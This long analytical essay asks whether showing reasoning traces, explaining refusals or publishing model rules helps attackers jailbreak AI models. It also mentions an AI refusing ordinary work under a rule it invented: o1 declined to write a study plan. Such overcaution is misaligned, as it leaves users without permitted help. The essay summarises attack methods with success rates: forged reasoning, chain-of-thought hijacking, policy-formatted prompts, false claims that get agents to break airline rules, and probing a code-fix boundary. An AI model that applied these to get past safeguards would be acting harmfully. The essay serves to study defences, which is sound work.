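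It is hard to say how much difference visible reasoning makes. Adversa published a few examples but no success rate, and it didn't report a comparable series of attempts by someone who couldn't see the reasoning. A model's replies vary, so a third or fourth attempt may succeed by luck. Adversa also described a progression in which each failed attempt reveals another 20% of the model's defences until the fifth attempt succeeds. These figures are too neat to be measurements, and Adversa doesn't explain how anyone would measure a percentage of a model's defences. The firm sells red-teaming services, so it benefits when companies worry about this kind of weakness.

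Adversa was more careful about other models. Its co-founder Alex Polyakov told SecurityWeek that most mainstream chatbots don't show users their full reasoning or spell out their safety logic. He was probably wrong to include DeepSeek, whose app had displayed R1's full trace that January, but his general point limits what we can infer from K2 Think.

K2 Think leaked the names and wording of particular instructions used to enforce its rules. Someone who knew only that the model was supposed to refuse help with car theft would not have known these details. The model also had a separate flaw, which was that a user could talk it out of its rules at all. Adversa's first suggestion is to remove references to specific rules from the displayed reasoning, which would still let users see most of the trace.

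### Attacks that don't need to see the reasoning

Several attacks that never look at the target's reasoning work almost as well as attacks that do, which suggests that hiding traces is not a strong defence. Even so, some researchers who design attacks regard hidden reasoning as an obstacle. *SAGE-COT*, an anonymous conference submission, criticises earlier attacks for relying on reasoning that the attacker can observe.

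Poorghaffar Aghdam, Yıldırım and Sav (2026), in *BrainwashedLLM*, developed an attack on a small model of their own, without querying the targets, and tried it on four larger open-weight models. With five tries per request, success rates ranged from 74% to 98%, compared with 20% to 48% without the attack. The H-CoT method, which uses the target's reasoning, succeeded on 90% to 98% of requests with the same four models. The largest gap between the two methods on any one model was 16 percentage points, and some of it may be due to the methods being tested on different sets of requests.

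This attack requires a different kind of access, because the attacker has to insert text where the target's reasoning begins. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do that. Poorghaffar Aghdam and colleagues exclude services that hide their reasoning, which they say prevent the attack by design. But a developer could show users its model's reasoning and still refuse to accept any reasoning that the model hadn't written.

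Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, did not need that kind of special access. They surrounded harmful requests with long stretches of harmless puzzle-solving and achieved success rates of 99% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% on o4-mini, 100% on Grok 3 mini and 94% on Claude 4 Sonnet. The puzzles contain no information about the target's rules. In a pilot test from the same paper, an open model complied with 27% of 100 harmful instructions when the researchers cut its reasoning short, and with 80% when they encouraged it to reason for longer than usual. This weakness does not depend on whether anyone can read the model's reasoning.

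### When the trace contains the answer

Displaying the reasoning can also make a jailbreak succeed in a much simpler way, because the model may write out harmful material while thinking and then leave it out of the answer. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) includes an example in which Claude Opus 4.8 gave a harmless answer but its hidden reasoning contained the harmful information.

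Illendula and colleagues measured how often this happens in a test separate from their work on agents. They gave three recent open-weight models a fictional bank's customer records, told them to keep the records private, and used short passages of fake reasoning in 6,000 attempts to extract the data. The models leaked data in 629 attempts. In 20.8% of those leaks, the data appeared only in the reasoning.

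An attacker who could see everything therefore succeeded in about 10.5% of attempts, and one who could see only the answers would have succeeded in about 8.3%. Showing the reasoning increased the number of successes by about a quarter, though the attacker had learned nothing about the models' rules. A developer could reduce this risk by checking both the trace and the answer before displaying either. The check has to come first because anyone watching could copy a harmful response before it was removed. Kuo and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek-R1 often displayed such a response and then replaced it with a refusal.

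### How newer models do

Newer models seem to resist forged reasoning better, though the evidence is patchy. Ye and colleagues' forgeries worked much less often on the GPT-5 family than on o4-mini. In the bank test, which used still newer models, short, generic imitations of reasoning succeeded in 8.6% to 11.7% of attempts, depending on the model. These tasks differ too much to show a trend. Ye and colleagues expect further training to help models recognise forged reasoning, but doubt it will remove the underlying confusion about which text is the model's own.

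There is less evidence on the closed models that people use in late 2026. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with automated attackers that could read only the text the models returned. This is realistic for an outside attacker, but it doesn't show how much access to the raw reasoning would have helped. *GPT-Red* (2026) is more relevant. Its automated attacker learned from a target's responses and beat an attacker that made the same number of independent attempts, especially when both had many queries. But the feedback included a record of what the target did, token probabilities and scores from other models, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from visible reasoning.

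A more useful experiment would repeat Liang and colleagues' test on a model that usually takes hundreds of attempts to jailbreak, with its safety classifiers switched on. One group of attackers would see only the answers, a second would also see a summary of the reasoning, and a third would see the raw trace. The researchers would record how often each group succeeded and how many queries it needed, because a developer that bans suspicious accounts cares about both. An outsider could run this on an open-weight model, but for a closed model the developer would have to supply the raw traces. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already employ red-teamers who could run the experiment and find out whether security is a good reason to withhold the raw reasoning from customers.

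## Do explained refusals help attackers more than honest users?

A developer that hides its model's reasoning must still decide what the model tells people when it refuses. Naming the general concern probably helps honest users more than attackers, but naming the exact detail behind the refusal may well help attackers more. The evidence about attackers is indirect, because the studies of visible reasoning varied whether attackers could read the model's reasoning, and none varied only the wording of the refusal.

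### Four replies to one question

Suppose two people ask a chatbot how burglars get past a particular make of front-door lock. One has just moved into a house with that lock, and the other wants to rob her. The chatbot can't tell them apart, so both get the same reply.

| Reply | What the homeowner learns | What the burglar learns |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal: the model can't help with that | That she should ask somebody else | That this wording failed |
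| Refusal with a reason: the model doesn't explain how to open other people's locks | That a question about choosing a better lock would probably work | That he might do better posing as an owner |
| Partial answer: the lock is weak by current standards, and a locksmith can fit a stronger one | Most of what she needs | That the house is a promising target, and how much detail the model will give |
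| Misleading non-answer: the lock has no known weakness | Something false, which may persuade her to keep it | Something false, which he can check |

The misleading reply is the worst of the four for the homeowner, because she has no reason to doubt it. The partial answer is the most useful to her, but it is the only honest reply that gives the burglar any information about the lock.

Reasons also differ in how much they reveal. "I don't explain how to open other people's locks" is a statement of values, and a burglar learns little from it because he already knows that people disapprove of burglary. "I declined because you didn't mention owning the lock" is much closer to enforcement detail, since he can infer from it that he should claim to own the lock in his next message.

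### Admitting a refusal and explaining it

A model can say that it is declining without saying why. OpenAI and Anthropic both treat disclosing a refusal as close to mandatory and explaining it as mostly optional.

OpenAI's Model Spec of October 29, 2026 makes honesty and transparency one of its five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model can meet that standard without giving a reason for a refusal, but not if it pretends to answer while refusing.

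The October 2025 edition, which has detailed examples of refusals, is probably still a good guide to OpenAI's thinking. Mowshowitz compared the two editions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the same red lines. But OpenAI has since dropped most of its detailed style guidance, so its models may now have more freedom in how they word a refusal. They may also not follow the document: Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, pointed out that OpenAI concedes its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

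In the 2025 edition, OpenAI told its models to be explicit when they can't follow an instruction. In one example, a business has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. The model should say it can't answer in miles, then give the distance in kilometres. OpenAI considers it a violation to switch to kilometres silently, because that misleads the user. But the model shouldn't mention the business's instruction, so the user learns that there is a restriction but not where it came from.

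OpenAI set no equally general duty to give reasons. When somebody asks how to grow more of a dangerous pathogen, the recommended reply is just "Sorry, I can't help with that." The same reply is a violation when a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, because that user has a legitimate goal. The model should decline and offer help with appealing the insurer's decision. The recommended reply still doesn't explain what is wrong with forging a signature, but the user probably needs the alternative more than an explanation.

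OpenAI did want reasons in two cases. If local law forces a model to leave out something the Spec would otherwise allow, the model must say what type of information it removed and why. And if a user asks why the model won't write erotica, the model should discuss the policy. In OpenAI's example, it cites the published Spec and mentions that the rule might change. Refusing again would be a violation, and so would letting the user argue the model out of the rule.

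OpenAI also limited what an explanation may contain. Some of its detailed policies on dangerous information contain dangerous information themselves, so a model that quoted them could reveal it. If a user probes for confidential instructions, the model should refuse without confirming or denying that they exist. It may say something untrue only as a last resort, either to protect instructions explicitly marked as confidential or when a user is clearly trying to trick it into revealing them.

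Another rule forbids the model from asking about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. OpenAI gave no reason for this, but an obvious one is that an attacker who is asked "Do you intend to build this bomb?" will know to say no.

In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. Businesses that build on Claude can't switch this off. Claude doesn't always have to give its reasons for declining, but it must not give a deliberately weakened answer while pretending it has done its best.

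This last rule matters for partial answers. A model can honestly give the homeowner only general advice if it admits that it is leaving out the details. Presenting that advice as though nothing more were known would mislead her, even if every sentence were true.

### Safe completions

OpenAI has also changed its training to favour partial answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. Earlier models were trained to comply fully or refuse, depending on whether they judged a request malicious. This works badly for *dual-use* requests, which can serve innocent or harmful purposes. An attacker can get a full answer by hiding his purpose, and an honest person can be refused because the question sounds alarming.

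A *safe completion* is the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy. Training rewards the model according to what it writes, whatever the user seems to want. The reward is

r = h × s

where h is a score for helpfulness and s a score for safety, each between 0 and 1. Suppose full instructions for opening the lock score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and general advice scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give general advice. Helpfulness includes giving a well-explained refusal and suggesting safe alternatives, so an explained refusal also earns more than a bare one.

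Yuan and colleagues reported that the method made models safer on dual-use requests and substantially more helpful than training them to refuse. When the models failed, their failures were less severe. These comparisons scored the models' replies to fixed requests and didn't measure what a persistent attacker could do with those replies.

In principle, a safe completion should reveal little that an attacker can exploit, because it depends less on the user's story. A burglar who claims to own the lock gets the same general advice as one who claims nothing, so knowing the rule hardly helps him. A rule that depends on stated intent is easier to exploit. Under the 2025 Spec, a model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for somebody who merely asks, but not for somebody who says they want to know how much explosive to buy. Anyone who reads both examples learns to leave out the purpose.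 This matters little here, since the formula for the volume of a sphere is in school textbooks, but it would matter more if the answer were hard to find.

Attackers can exploit partial answers too, by combining them. Ten answers may each be harmless and still add up to something the model would have refused to write all at once. An attacker can also ask for slightly more detail each time and see where the model stops. A developer that relies on safe completions therefore needs to judge the whole conversation, and ideally the whole account, as well as each reply.

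### How people respond to explanations

*"As an AI language model, I cannot"* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways for a chatbot to refuse a request. Participants found brief denials without a reason more frustrating than the other refusals, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked replies that redirected them to something the chatbot could do, much like OpenAI's insurance claim example.

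Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people judge 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. Replies that gave general information without actionable details did best, cutting negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The user's motive made almost no difference to the ratings. This is weak evidence against the idea that partial answers please only honest people, though a user can like an answer without being able to do harm with it.

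Both studies measured what people thought of a reply, not whether they understood the rule afterwards or asked a better question next time. A false explanation can also satisfy people. OpenAI's o1 once refused to write a study plan because of a policy it had invented, and a polite explanation of that policy would have improved the user's opinion of the model without making them better informed.

Content moderation provides better evidence about behaviour. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed 32 million posts on Reddit, where moderators sometimes explain why they removed a post. Users who received explanations had lower odds of having later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which is encouraging for AI developers because paying people to explain every refusal would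 be impractical.

This was an observational study, so part of the difference may have another cause. For example, moderators may take more trouble to explain themselves to people who seem likely to listen. The comparison with AI is also imperfect because Reddit posts are public. If someone rewords a forbidden post to get it past a filter, other users can still see it and complain, but they can't see a private conversation with a chatbot. If an AI developer found that explained refusals led to fewer refusals later, it would have to read a sample of the later requests to find out whether honest users had learned what they could ask for or attackers had learned to reword forbidden requests.

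### What the attacker already knows

A broad explanation probably helps honest users more than attackers, because an attacker usually knows why the model refused him, while someone refused by mistake usually doesn't.

Suppose a model refuses to help an attacker break into a server, and he is already 95% sure that it objected to hacking. A label that confirms this gives him about 0.07 bits of information. Now suppose a filter for biological weapons blocks a student's question about growing yeast. If she thought such a filter was only 5% likely to be the reason, a label naming it gives her about 4.3 bits, nearly sixty times as much. She can then rephrase her question, complain, or try another model.

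The advantage shrinks as the explanation becomes more specific. Neither the student nor the attacker could have guessed which phrase set off a filter or how close the request came to the threshold, so both would learn a great deal from being told. The student would use the information once, but the attacker could use it on every later attempt and share it with others.

A suitable experiment would give three groups of attackers the same model with different kinds of refusal: one with no explanation, one naming a broad category, and one naming the detail that triggered it. It would count the queries each group needed to succeed. It would also give honest users some requests that the model wrongly refuses, and count how many users eventually got an answer. Without such an experiment, it is hard to say how specific an explanation can be before it helps attackers more than honest users.

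### Reviewing code and fixing code

Attackers can also locate a boundary without an explanation, by comparing what a model refuses with what it accepts. A dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows that this can take little effort.

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer. Willison, who reproduced the company's statement, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute and recorded that it stopped answering at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time that day.

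The government believed that someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the White House's report on the method. According to her account, which Willison also quotes, researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but it fixed the code when they asked it to. In several more manual steps, the researchers turned the results into scripts that tested whether the fixes worked.

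Moussouris didn't think this was a jailbreak. She told *The Atlantic* that it was "the model working as intended", because people who defend software need to find flaws, fix them and check the fixes. She thought Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing code. Willison agreed, and worried that officials who had heard for months about AI-written cyberattacks would now ban any model that could help secure software.

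Anthropic called the method a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the method found a few minor flaws that were already known. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a bypass, and that defenders used this ability every day. It also said that the government's letter contained no specific details of the security concern, and that it had so far received only verbal evidence.

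These accounts come from Anthropic and from an expert. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion, and she said the company wasn't paying her. The accounts may still leave out whatever worried the government most, but nobody seems to dispute that Fable 5 refused one request and accepted a closely related one.

The researchers needed only two kinds of request to find this boundary. An explanation of the first refusal would have helped them very little, and hiding the reason wouldn't have protected the boundary, because the weakness was in the overlap between the two tasks.

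The case is weaker evidence about other subjects. Attack and defence overlap unusually closely in software security, and these researchers knew the field. Someone who knew less might have given up after the first refusal, and an explanation might have kept them going. No second group of researchers received an explanation, so we can't measure how much one would have helped.

OpenAI accepted a similar overlap in its 2025 Spec. A model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but it should tell a shopkeeper which common methods to look out for, even though a thief could use the same list. OpenAI called this "not ideal" but thought it impractical to withhold everything that could be misused. It treats such cases as misuse by the user and may act against the user's account. For a boundary like this, monitoring how people use the model protects a developer more than concealing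 the rule does.

OpenAI closed one such gap in the same document. If a user asks a model to persuade him to change his vote, the model should give general arguments for the other candidate without tailoring them to his age, family and worries. Otherwise, OpenAI noted, anyone could get around the ban on targeted persuasion by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate. Because the rule no longer depends on who the user claims to be, OpenAI can publish both the rule and the trick it prevents.

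### Decoy answers

Some researchers would go further than withholding reasons and give attackers false information. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes ProAct, a defence against automated attacks that keep trying until they succeed. When ProAct detects such an attack, it returns a decoy that looks like a successful jailbreak but contains nothing harmful, so the attacker's software treats the attack as successful and stops. ProAct reduced attack success rates by up to 92%, and combined with other defences it reduced the success rate of the latest attacks to zero.

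Decoys can work so well because they end the attacker's search early. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of getting a real answer. An attacker who receives ordinary refusals will succeed within 100 attempts about 87% of the time. Now suppose half of the failed attempts produce a decoy good enough to fool the attacker's software. Each attempt then has a 2% chance of ending the search with a real answer and a 49% chance of ending it with a fake one, so the attacker gets a real answer only about 4% of the time.

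But decoys work only on an attacker who stops without checking. An attacker who tests each apparent success and keeps going after a fake is back to 87%, and loses only the time spent testing. Testing malware may take a few minutes, but testing instructions for a weapon could be slow, expensive and dangerous, so decoys should offer more protection there.

The main objection to decoys is that the model has to deceive people, some of whom will be innocent. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are attacks, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of honest requests. The model would send decoys to 90 attackers and 999 honest people, or about eleven honest people for every attacker. If it had refused them, those 999 would at least know to look elsewhere. With decoys, a nurse who asks an urgent question about an overdose might get a confident answer designed to be useless. A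 detector that flagged only one honest request in 10,000 would reduce the number of honest people deceived to about ten, but they would have no way of knowing they had been deceived.

Decoys also conflict with what developers have promised. Anthropic asks Claude not to pass off a weakened answer as a real one, and a decoy would do that. OpenAI's exception for lying as a last resort was meant to protect confidential instructions, and it doesn't obviously cover inventing a fake answer to a chemistry question. A developer that wanted to use decoys would have to either change its values document or break it. If it announced the change, attackers would know to check their results, and checking would defeat the decoys.

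A developer could limit the harm by sending decoys only to accounts it has already decided to ban. This would spare most honest users, since a single odd question wouldn't trigger a decoy. It would also have an advantage over closing the account at once, because an attacker who loses an account knows he has been caught and can open another, while one who believes he has succeeded may not bother.

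## Does publishing a model's rules help people break them?

Published rules probably help attackers most when a rule depends on something the model accepts without checking, such as whether a customer bought insurance. In the closest thing to a controlled test, an automated attacker succeeded 70% of the time when it studied an airline's rules first and 55% when it did not. There is much less evidence that publishing broad values helps attackers. Some attacks that seem to exploit a model's rules only imitate the format of a rulebook.

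### Three ways to use a rule

Suppose a pharmacy publishes the rules for its repeat-prescription chatbot. The chatbot may replace missing sedatives only if the patient has reported a theft to the police, must follow the pharmacist's instructions over a customer's, and may send at most 30 tablets per order. A man who wants to hoard sedatives could claim that he has reported a theft to the police, write a message that seems to come from the pharmacist, or order 30 tablets repeatedly.

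The lie about the theft uses the details of the rule, because he might not have guessed that a police report mattered. The forged message hardly uses them, because anyone could guess that a pharmacist outranks a customer. He just needs a message that looks right. Ordering 30 tablets at a time also uses the details of the rule, but the pharmacy has decided to allow orders of that size, so he does harm only by combining them.

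Keeping a model's rules secret can stop only the attacks that depend on knowing them. An attack that works by looking official works just as well when the attacker hasn't read the rules.

### False claims to qualify

In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM (2025) tested false claims on customer-service agents, models that can change bookings as well as answer questions. In each of 20 cases, an airline customer wanted something the airline's policy forbade, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the forbidden action, which is a stricter test than asking another model whether a reply looks harmful.

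The attacker was a team of models. One read the policy and picked out the relevant parts, another planned a deception around them, a third listed facts to withhold, and a fourth talked to the agent. For example, the attacker might falsely claim to have bought insurance and avoid mentioning that the ticket was the cheapest type. The researchers then removed parts of the team to see how much each contributed. They ran every case four times, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the model talking to it.

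| Attacker | Success per attempt | Cases won at least once in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Full team | 70.0% | 17 of 20 |
| Team without the policy reader | 55.0% | 15 of 20 |
| Team without the deception planner | 46.6% | 12 of 20 |
| Emotional appeals only | 50.0% | 13 of 20 |
| Ordinary customer who just asks | 42.5% | 12 of 20 |

Reading the policy added 15 percentage points to the success rate, or 12 successes in 80 attempts. Attackers gained a similar 19 points from knowing how the MELON defence worked. If the attempts were independent, a gap of 15 points would arise by chance about one time in twenty. They weren't fully independent, since each case accounted for four attempts. The planner normally worked from the policy reader's extracts, so without them it probably had no information about the rules. The test is small, but it suggests that the text of the rules helped.

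Reading the policy helped only attackers who lied. A team that had read the policy but didn't plan to deceive did hardly better than a customer who simply asked. The advantage also shrank with repeated attempts. After four, the policy reader had won the team only two more cases.

The result varied between models. When GPT-4o attacked DeepSeek-V3, the full team succeeded 53.8% of the time and the ordinary customer 52.5%, so reading and planning combined added almost nothing. Against Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the full team succeeded 80% of the time. All of these models are old now, and Nakash and colleagues didn't let the attacker learn from one attempt to the next, as a real one would.

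An airline's policy is also much more detailed than a values document. It consists largely of conditions about fares, insurance and reasons for travel, and a liar can pretend to meet each of them. Honest customers also need this information to know whether they can get their money back.

Nakash and colleagues ran a second test in a shop setting, where the agent had to verify a customer's identity with a software tool before doing anything sensitive. Even the full team got GPT-4o to break this rule in only 3 of 120 attempts. Other agents broke it more often, with Qwen2.5 doing so in about 32% of attempts, but every agent resisted better than it had in the airline test. The two tests differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that a rule is safer to publish if the model can check whether somebody meets its conditions, because knowing the conditions doesn't help an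 attacker who can't meet them.

A model may still refuse a request framed to fit a published exception. OpenAI's o1 refused nearly all the requests that Kuo and colleagues framed to fit the company's exception for education.

OpenAI has written at least one newer rule with this kind of lie in mind. The October 2026 Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, has the model treat the side effects of its actions as real "unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even if the task is described as a simulation or a test. Someone who reads this learns that "it's only a test" is a poor excuse and that an explicit instruction would work better, so the rule works only as well as the model can tell who may give that instruction.

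### Claiming a higher rank

Attackers didn't need to know OpenAI's ranking of instructions to use the best-known attack of the general type it seems to invite, in which they impersonate someone near the top. The security company HiddenLayer announced this attack, Policy Puppetry, in April 2025. It disguises a request as a policy file. In *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*, McCauley, Yeung and colleagues (2025) reported that a single prompt could work on all the major frontier models of the time. SecurityWeek named models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and noted that the prompt needed minor adjustments for some of them.

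This attack relies on formatting text to look like a policy. According to HiddenLayer, the text doesn't have to be in any particular policy language, as long as the model can interpret it as policy. The attacker doesn't quote or exploit a real OpenAI or Anthropic rule, so a developer that had never published anything about its model's values would have been just as exposed. The likely cause, based on Ye and colleagues' later work on forged reasoning, is that models identify the source of a passage largely by how it sounds.

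However, SecurityWeek also quoted HiddenLayer as saying that such attacks are "extremely effective when handcrafted to circumvent a specific system prompt". An attacker who tailors a forgery to a business's system prompt is using the prompt's contents, so the business has reason to worry about a leak. This doesn't show that publishing a values document does any harm. HiddenLayer also sells protection against these attacks, so it benefits if they sound effective.

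The ranking itself gives an attacker very little, because anyone would guess that a developer outranks a user. Publishing it may even help models resist attacks. The Model Spec is the only source of instructions at the highest level, so any message that claims to add one is false, whoever wrote it. A model that had fully learned this could reject all such messages without considering how convincing they were.

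Current training may not achieve that. Nakash and colleagues told their agents that the policy ranked above the system prompt, and the system prompt above the user, and they put special tags around the policy. This did little to stop the attacks. Repeating the relevant parts of the policy before each reply worked better against a single attempt, but attackers given four attempts still succeeded in more than 80% of cases. The agents were given the right ranking but often failed to apply it, and hiding the ranking from customers wouldn't correct that fault in the model.

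### Requests just inside the line

A precise rule shows people how far they can go. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that the examples in its Spec usually pair a good reply with a bad one, often for a hard request "near an important decision boundary". In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without asking for an ethical justification. Such examples are a very good starting point for someone looking for the limits of what a model will do.

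But the developer has chosen to allow requests just inside the line. An attacker who stays inside it can get something he shouldn't have only if the developer put the line in the wrong place, or if he can combine several permitted answers, like the man who keeps ordering 30 tablets. Hiding the line would delay him in either case, but moving it would stop him in the first and counting the orders would stop him in the second.

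The newest examples may also reveal less than the old ones. Mowshowitz complains that many of those OpenAI added in October 2026 have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations point the same way, so readers don't learn what the model should do in difficult cases. Attackers and critics both learn little about the boundary from easy examples.

Developers already use written policies to generate attacks. In *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026), an attacking model received 14 safety policies and wrote 20,000 prompts for each, aimed at Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Further training on nine of the policies made the attacker two to four times as successful, on those nine and on policies it hadn't trained on, so much of what it learned was a general skill rather than a way to exploit the wording of one rule. It used the policies mainly to decide what to ask for. A list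 of forbidden subjects helps testers cover everything, but a person who wants help with one particular crime doesn't need the list.

### Rules that train a classifier

Anthropic has published the more sensitive rules behind a safety classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that learn from a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content that is separate from the constitution setting out Claude's values. In the paper's chemical weapons example, permitted content includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while restricted content includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals.

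The researchers use the list to create training data, and the classifiers don't consult it when a request arrives. A model with no safety training writes questions that cover every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers then create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques, and another model invents new attacks. They train one classifier to judge what users write and another to judge the model's reply after each fragment, stopping the reply if its score passes a threshold. They also train on a large amount of ordinary, harmless text so that the classifiers don't block too much.

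An attacker who has read the rules knows roughly what the classifiers should block, but not what they actually block. That depends on thousands of generated training examples and on the blocking threshold. It won't match the written categories exactly, and the attacker can find the mismatches only by sending queries. For example, the training examples include translations, so the classifiers may block a request in French even though every rule is in English.

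The paper prints the full constitutions for this example in an appendix, but leaves out some other details of the method "to preserve system security". Anthropic evidently considered parts of its engineering more sensitive than these rules. It may still withhold parts of the constitutions it uses for its current products.

### What the testers knew

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on nearly every question in a subject. The testers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues' central estimate of the total effort was 4,720 hours, and their cautious estimate was over 3,000.

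No report showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. When the researchers required detail similar to the unguarded model's, no tester got answers to more than six. One report looked like a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to a software fault that no written rule would have revealed. The fault let out up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

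The prototype also refused many harmless requests. A later version, built to block requests about chemical weapons, raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. It blocked over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

Testers knew the ten questions and were paid according to how many they got answered. From this they knew what to aim for, but not what the classifiers would block. The constitutions printed in the paper came out after the red-teaming, so testers could have studied them only if Anthropic had shared them privately. Sharma and colleagues didn't compare testers who had the rules with those who didn't. The 3,000 hours of red-teaming are good evidence that the prototype was hard to beat, but they don't show how much easier it would have been for someone who had read its constitution.

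In February 2025, days after the paper appeared, Anthropic held a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants over about a week. Four got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. These participants could read the published rules, and they did better than the invited testers. But they faced a different version of the system and different questions, so their better results don't show that the published rules helped.

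Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) developed a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It includes probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and "exchange" classifiers, which judge a question and its answer together. Testers recruited through the bug-bounty company HackerOne attacked it, as did the British and American governments' AI institutes. An attacker can't work out a probe's decision from the written rules, because it depends on numbers inside the model that outsiders never see. The more a classifier relies on such numbers instead of its written rules, the less those rules help an attacker.

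### Rules or judgment

If precise rules help people deceive a model, its developer could publish broad values instead and leave the details to the model's judgment. Anthropic leans this way, though for a different reason. *Claude's Constitution* lists several benefits of clear rules, including that violations are easier to identify and that rules "make it harder to manipulate the model into behaving badly". But it also warns that rules often fail to anticipate every situation. It keeps a few hard constraints and otherwise prefers good values and judgment.

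The company that relies most on judgment concedes that rules are harder to manipulate, which weakens the case that vaguer documents would be more secure.

OpenAI leans towards rules. In March 2026 it wanted its rules to be clear enough that one reader could write a reply to a realistic request and another could clearly tell whether the reply followed them. It also argued that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable, and that people would have no way to debate what a model should refuse if its only rule was to "be helpful and safe". But it accepted that a written constitution can't foresee every case. By October, OpenAI was asking models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new Spec discusses the spirit of instructions at more length than the old one, and Mowshowitz notes a new line against getting round restrictions by delegating or acting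 indirectly.

*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users and developers can change most of OpenAI's published rules, so nobody needs to break those. Precise wording therefore matters to attackers only for the firm limits, and many of those are prohibitions that anyone could guess.

### Harder to game or harder to audit?

Judgment helps a model resist people who exploit loopholes in its rules. A pharmacy chatbot that applies "at most 30 tablets per order" literally will fill a customer's seventh order in a week, but one that understands the reason for the limit might notice and stop. Even an attacker who has read the whole policy can't be sure which order will look suspicious.

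But a model that relies on judgment can be persuaded. A man with a good enough story about a lost suitcase and a sick mother may well change its opinion of what is reasonable, though he couldn't change a fixed limit of 30 tablets. If the model's answers vary, he can also keep retelling the story with small changes until one version works.

A language model uses judgment even to apply a clear rule, so the contrast is weaker than it sounds. The airline agents had a written policy, but customers who simply asked for forbidden things got them in 42.5% of attempts. Customers who made emotional appeals, which don't change what the policy allows, got them in 50%. The agents also answered the same request differently on different runs. Ordinary software that counted tablets would refuse the thirty-first every time. A developer that wants a rule enforced that reliably has to build the check outside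 the model, and can then publish the rule with little risk.

It is much clearer that judgment is harder to audit. OpenAI tests its models against scenarios drawn from the statements in its Spec, and reported that compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Later models scored slightly lower, with 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI could calculate these figures only because the Spec contains statements specific enough to test. The text is also an unreliable guide for attackers, since even the best of these models departed from it in about one test in nine.

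A broad document can still be useful to an auditor. The law professor Yuval Shany, whose views appear in the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, thinks Claude's constitution contributes to accountability although much of it consists of principles. The constitution defines its terms, ranks its priorities and gives many examples, so a critic can at least ask whether Claude weighed the right things. But it is harder to show that a model weighed them badly than to show that it did something forbidden. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI similarly notes that a rule never to produce certain content is easier to assess than a balance between two principles.

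Chan wants developers to report how well their models follow their own documents, but he warns that a developer under pressure to show good results might make its rules vaguer or leave out the ones its model follows poorly. He also warns that publishing the metrics a developer monitors could help attackers undermine its safety filters.

Vague rules probably hurt auditors more than attackers. Suppose a man is trying to collect sedatives through a pharmacy's chatbot. He doesn't need to know the pharmacy's rule, because he can try different stories until one works. An inspector who learns that the chatbot sent him 60 tablets in one order can prove a breach if the published limit is 30. If the pharmacy has published only that its chatbot uses good sense, she has to argue about whether 60 was sensible.

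## How long do hidden rules and hidden reasoning stay hidden?

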